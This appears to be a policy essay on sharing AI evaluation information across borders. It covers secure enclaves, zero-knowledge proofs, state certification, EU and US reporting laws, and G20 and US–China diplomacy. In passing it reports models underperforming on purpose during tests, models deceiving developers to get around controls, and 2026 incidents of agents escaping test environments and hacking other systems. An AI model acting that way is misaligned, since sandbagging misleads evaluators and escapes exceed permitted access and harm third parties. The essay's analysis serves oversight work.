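These records would help standard setters indirectly, by linking a tested model to the one in use. They would not show how dangerous the model is or include undeclared chips. They also have to arrive in time. Daley points out that if the system detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

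### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley argues that inspectors' promises to ignore what they weren't meant to see are not enough. He wants *filterability*, which requires that the answer to the agreed question be separable from everything else, technically and institutionally, and that the inspected party be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone relied on a method, experts would test how much information it leaks when the same question is repeated and when a rival combines the answers with other data.

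Information theorists measure leakage in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If every whole-number score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, revealing the exact score gives away about 6.7 bits, while revealing only whether it is below 60 gives away just under one. Repeated answers give away more, as regular average scores do. If a developer can prove that its models score below 60 in March and June but can't in September, outsiders know roughly when the models became dangerous.

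The most encouraging evidence is a recent study that, according to Daley, measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He thinks it demonstrates a method but doesn't show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

An enclave provides some filterability, because both sides approve the code and can read a log of what it did. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer produces everything it sends, so it knows exactly what the other side has received. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) addresses a similar problem in commercial services, where users want to hold providers accountable for what a protected system discloses. None of these methods can control what an intelligence service works out from other sources. Daley expects filterability to slow the feedback loop between fear of spying and demands for access, but not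 to end it.

If proofs were easy to produce, silence would also reveal more, because a developer could no longer cite the burden of disclosure. People would assume that a developer without a proof had scored 60 or more, so developers with strong models would lose their privacy even if they disclosed nothing.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A signed "below 60" is only as informative as the test. If the institute chose poor questions, the score would be meaningless even if the enclave computed it correctly, and a standards committee that couldn't see the questions would have no way to tell. The institute could publish the hash of its test at the start and the harmless questions after a year or so, as with delayed scores. Experts could then judge the test and confirm that it was the one the developer's model took. Until then, the committee would have to trust the institute.

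The proof also doesn't show that the test measured the model's full ability. It covers the weights the developer chose to commit, and the developer might have trained them to fail at hacking, knowing that a few hours of further training would restore the ability. The hash would stop the developer from selling a different version as the tested one, but not from keeping a stronger version for itself. Some models also underperform on purpose when they are tested, as Schnabl and colleagues note. Even tests run in good faith can underestimate a model if they allow too few tries.

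Secrecy makes this harder to fix. Good testers watch a model fail, work out why and change their approach, and they can't do that if all they see is "below 60". Google's pilot avoided the problem by letting AVERI read the model's answers, but in a serious cyber test the answers might include working attacks. A reasonable compromise would be to develop the test openly on an open-weight model of similar ability, then run the finished version once in the enclave, although testers would still miss weaknesses specific to the closed model.

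A proof that one model scored below 60 gives a committee writing a standard no reason to choose 60 as the threshold. An enclave could help if several developers loaded their signed test results into it and it published only the lowest score at which any model had completed an intrusion. The committee would get a number it could use, and no developer would see another's results. But delegates would still have to judge whether that intrusion resembled a real one, and how much the model would have helped an attacker who already had other tools. They could learn that only from people who had studied the attacks and were free to explain them.

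## What would make a frontier state or company agree to share?

Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs can make sharing less harmful, but they don't give anyone a reason to share. Several proposals therefore use rewards, trade restrictions or legal duties to change what a state or company stands to gain or lose.

Such a scheme helps standard setters only if it can persuade the state that gains most from secrecy, at present usually the United States, to share information. It also has to keep working while the United States and China compete, and the information has to reach the people who draft standards.

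### Access in return for participation

Ho and colleagues describe four international bodies that could help govern advanced AI.

| Body | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on risks and benefits, as the UN's climate panel does | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | Persuading states to join |
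| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and advanced models | Getting access to the models |

Ho and colleagues suggest encouraging states to join the governance organisation by offering them computing power or AI technology, perhaps from the collaborative. A country that could never build a frontier model might well accept outside checks in return for using one.

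The offer would give the United States much less reason to share, since it already has the models. In the earlier ten-state example, someone else would have to offer the United States a reward worth more than 3 units to it. Other countries do have things American developers need. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. But Taiwan depends on American military support, so it is unlikely to bargain hard.

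Access to chips could do more to persuade China to share. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. He could have asked for test results instead of money. However, Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, and the offer will lose value as China makes better chips of its own.

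Ho and colleagues warn that rewards of this kind could spread dual-use technology. Recipients might copy a model or fail to protect it from theft. There is a nuclear precedent in Canada's agreement in the 1950s to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

Letting other countries use a model over the internet would be safer than giving them its weights, because the supplier could cut off anyone who misused it. But access that can be cut off is a less attractive reward, and after the American export controls of June 2026, a government might reasonably worry about losing it overnight. The government could instead download an open-weight model only a few months behind the best closed ones, with no conditions attached.

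### Starting with a small group

Ho and colleagues suggest that frontier states, or a group of friendly states with the right expertise, could deal with urgent risks first. A small group can decide quickly, but may find it harder to bring in other countries later, because those countries would have to accept rules they had no part in writing.

Willingness to share depends heavily on who else is in the group. A group of American allies could share sensitive results more easily, but it would leave out China. A group of just the United States and China would have most of the relevant information, but each country would be giving its share to its main rival.

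Emery-Xu and colleagues are sceptical that great powers would accept intrusive monitoring. They point out that nuclear inspections apply largely to regional powers, and find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Cyber weapons are particularly difficult to monitor because, unlike artillery shells, they depend on secrecy. Revealing the software flaws a state plans to exploit would let others fix them.

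The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at missile plants under the INF Treaty, though only on terms that kept the design of permitted missiles hidden, so that account of the history is a little too pessimistic.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. This would remove much of the rivalry and need less intrusive monitoring, but states would give up some sovereignty. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only nuclear power. It wanted to keep its bombs until the new system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. A state that led in AI would probably also want to keep its lead until the new organisation was working.

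### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify jurisdictions. It would judge whether a state had adequate AI rules and enforced them, and leave the inspection of companies to that state's regulator.

Under a proposal by Trager and colleagues, certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling them specialised chips. Governments are often reluctant to impose trade restrictions because each hopes that others will bear the cost. The proposal would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification. A state that refused to enforce the ban would lose its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcement only by acting together.

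Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign government supervises its airlines according to international standards, rather than inspecting each airline itself. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in September 2023.

Certification greatly reduces the information that has to cross borders to check compliance.

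| Information | If international inspectors visit developers | If an organisation certifies states |
|---|---|---|
| A model's test results | Seen by the inspectors | Stay with the national regulator |
| Weaknesses in its safeguards | Seen by the inspectors | Stay with the national regulator |
| Laws, budgets and staffing | Less important | The main evidence |
| Records of past inspections | Less important | A sample may be needed |

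A certifier can learn a lot from ordinary administrative facts, without seeing any test results. Suppose a country's developers release 30 frontier models a year, and testing each one properly takes an inspector 12 weeks. That comes to 360 weeks of work. If the regulator has six inspectors who each work 45 weeks a year, it has only 270 weeks, so it can't have tested every model properly.

It is harder to tell whether a well-staffed regulator is honest. A government could tell its inspectors to go easy on a national champion, and the paperwork would look fine. To find out, the certifier would need to read some inspection reports or watch an inspection, and some secrets would then cross the border. Trager and colleagues recognise that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to get at developers' technology, and suggest that frontier states design their own regulators to limit the spread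 of secrets.

The proposal also covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), AI laws often exempt defence and national security too, and governments frequently regulate those areas through unpublished documents. Outsiders can't tell whether the rules are secret or don't exist. A government might therefore protect a sensitive project from inspection by moving it to the defence ministry.

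### Would trade pressure work on the strongest state?

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, is the closest existing example of certification backed by economic pressure. In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its economic output. Many countries outside the organisation also follow its standards.

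The pressure works much less well on the United States. The task force rated American rules on identifying company owners as non-compliant in 2006 and again in 2016, but never put the country on the grey list. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Banks around the world need dollars, so nobody was going to cut the United States off financially.

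An import ban on American AI would be similarly hard to carry out. If a developer earned 40 per cent of its revenue abroad, and certified states accounted for three-quarters of that, the ban would put 30 per cent of its revenue at risk. That is a serious threat, but the importing countries would also lose access to the best models, and their companies would complain.

A ban on goods made with AI would also be difficult to enforce. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside the agreement, and this helped persuade countries to join. Its members considered extending the restrictions to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible. A customs officer would find it just as hard to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car part. It would be easier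 to restrict sales of the AI service itself.

Even if certification worked perfectly, someone would still have to write the standards that states enforce. A national regulator's delegates couldn't justify a threshold without revealing what the regulator had seen. Certification therefore helps with checking compliance much more than with setting thresholds.

### What the law already requires

Governments can also order companies to report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must tell the European Commission about it, test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer must also keep technical documents, including evaluation results, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request.

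A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model, covering its risks, tests and safeguards. They have to publish only summaries, and only where these help others assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

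California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | The AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
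| Protection for secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets and request only what they strictly need | Incident reports are exempt from public records requests; companies may redact what they publish | Companies may redact what they publish |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

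The maximum European penalty for a developer with a turnover of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion. It could pay California's maximum penalty out of a few minutes' revenue, although it might worry more about its reputation than about the money.

SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries, which the public never sees, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But its definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not meet either test.

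### The Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic

Escapes by AI agents in 2026 are testing the European rules. On 2 August the Commission gained powers to demand information about general-purpose models, examine them, restrict their sale and fine their developers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

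Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If the agents ran on unreleased models, the companies could say that their duties under the Act had not yet begun.

One reply is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which would include another company's computers. But that limit seems to be meant for planned trials, and an accidental escape doesn't fit it well. Another reply is that the Commission has said a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, and that developers of systemic-risk models have duties throughout it. Until a court decides, companies' legal grounds for withholding information are strongest for unreleased models, which are also the models standard setters have most trouble getting information about.

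A legal duty can get a company that wants to sell in Europe to share technical information, even if the American government would prefer it to stay silent. But the company can instead keep its best model out of Europe, as Meta did with some Llama models in 2024, when it complained of unpredictable regulation. And if the European Commission demanded details that American officials considered sensitive, the government could use export controls to forbid the company from supplying them.

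The reports don't automatically reach standards committees either, but the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Officials could then apply what they had learned from confidential reports without passing the reports on. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year of the incidents reported to it, which any drafter can read.

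### Britain's plan for the G20

In 2027 Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. In September 2026 Prime Minister Burnham told the UN that he wanted common standards to secure the "transparency and access" that countries need, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026).

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls the plan the Manchester Compact. Its principles include transparency, independent checks and quick reporting of incidents by developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

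That offer is the kind of reward Ho and colleagues describe, and it is fairly safe because testing expertise is less dangerous than a model. It will appeal most to countries without their own institute, and less to the United States, which already has CAISI.

The American government, by contrast, planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, Stan (2026) reported in September in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that Washington wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI while its own officials were divided. Existing bodies could still write common standards, but these positions make a new inspectorate very unlikely.

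*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' Greek summary of a Politico report, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describes the alternative as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from companies among the obstacles. Without the frontier states, a coalition could agree on how to test models but would have little to test.

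Britain has also weakened its own bargaining position. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This leaves AISI relying on companies' goodwill in the meantime. A minister said in a Hansard written answer on 27 November that the government would set out its full G20 priorities only after the Miami summit.

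### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The companies promised strong internal controls and an independent external auditor to assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board will read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump suggested that about ten people would oversee the arrangement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead,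 projecting optimism and self-policing.

Several competing developers promised the same external audits under the accord, which helps because each is more willing to pay for them if its rivals pay too. But the published steps send the auditor's findings to the company's own board, so these steps would not help a standards committee. The accord also puts no pressure on the American government to share anything.

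### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes much further. It calls on governments to require testing before the most advanced models are released, and to agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for testers so that one country can accept another's assessment.

Mutual recognition would reduce the information that crosses borders in much the same way as certification. If Japan trusted an American test, it would need to know only whether the model had passed, without seeing the model or the full results. The similarity may not be a coincidence, since two of the people who wrote the 2023 certification proposal worked at Microsoft. A company would also save money if it had to pass only one set of tests.

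The plan could help standard setters because governments would have to agree on test methods first, and methods are among the easiest things to share. But recognition requires each government to trust the other's testers. That is plausible between Japan and the United States, but it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting a certificate from CAISI, which works with American intelligence agencies.

### What the United States and China might agree on

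In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes this as part of a wider convergence in which governments with very different political systems worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

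According to the article, South Korean rules, a Chinese framework and a draft American bill all use a threshold of around 10²⁶ calculations in training to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. Rivals can agree on such a threshold fairly easily because nobody has to reveal what a model can do, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

Brookings gives a gloomier view of the same summer in the title of *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Both views can be right, because two governments can fear the same disasters even as they compete harder, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

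Agreements between the United States and China on AI have so far required very little disclosure. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither side had to prove it was complying. A protocol against terrorists would similarly appeal to both sides because each could tighten its own companies' safeguards without showing the other its best model. It might produce a shared definition of a serious incident or a common test on open-weight models, but would be much less likely to produce a score from an unreleased model.

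The table applies the three tests to the main designs.

| Design | Does it move the state that gains most from secrecy? | Does it survive rivalry? | Does information reach drafters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models or chips | Hardly; it mostly moves countries that are behind | Only while the supplier keeps its word | Only if the bargain requires it |
| Certifying states | Partly, through access to markets | Yes for civilian AI, if rivals trust each other's regulators | Very little |
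| EU reporting duties | Not the state, but they bind its companies | Until the state forbids disclosure or companies leave the market | Possibly, through common specifications |
| State laws in America | No | Yes, because nothing goes to a foreign government | Anonymous incident summaries |
| White House accord | No | Among American companies | No |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet | Unclear | Yes, if companies cooperate with AISI |
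| US–China protocol | For dangers that both sides fear | Probably, if it stays narrow | Definitions and perhaps test methods |

### Rewarding companies that report their own mistakes

Microsoft's proposal also calls for "protected sharing" of near misses and warning signs, separate from compulsory reports of serious incidents. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. Pilots can report a dangerous mistake to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes the names and makes the reports available to anyone who wants to improve safety. If pilots report an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence.

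A similar promise could persuade an AI developer to report an incident. Suppose an agent escapes during a test, the fine would be €1.2 billion, and outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of finding out. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of €240 million. Reporting would cost the company the whole fine plus perhaps €50 million in lost business, so it says nothing. If prompt reporting removed the fine, the company would lose only the €50 million and would do better to report.

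The protection would have to exclude deliberate violations, or companies could break the rules and then confess. Removing names would also hide identities less well than it does in aviation, since there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Still, a committee could learn which safeguards fail most often, and developers would have a reason to report failures soon after they happen. The protection would not stop a government from withholding the same information to keep it from a rival state.
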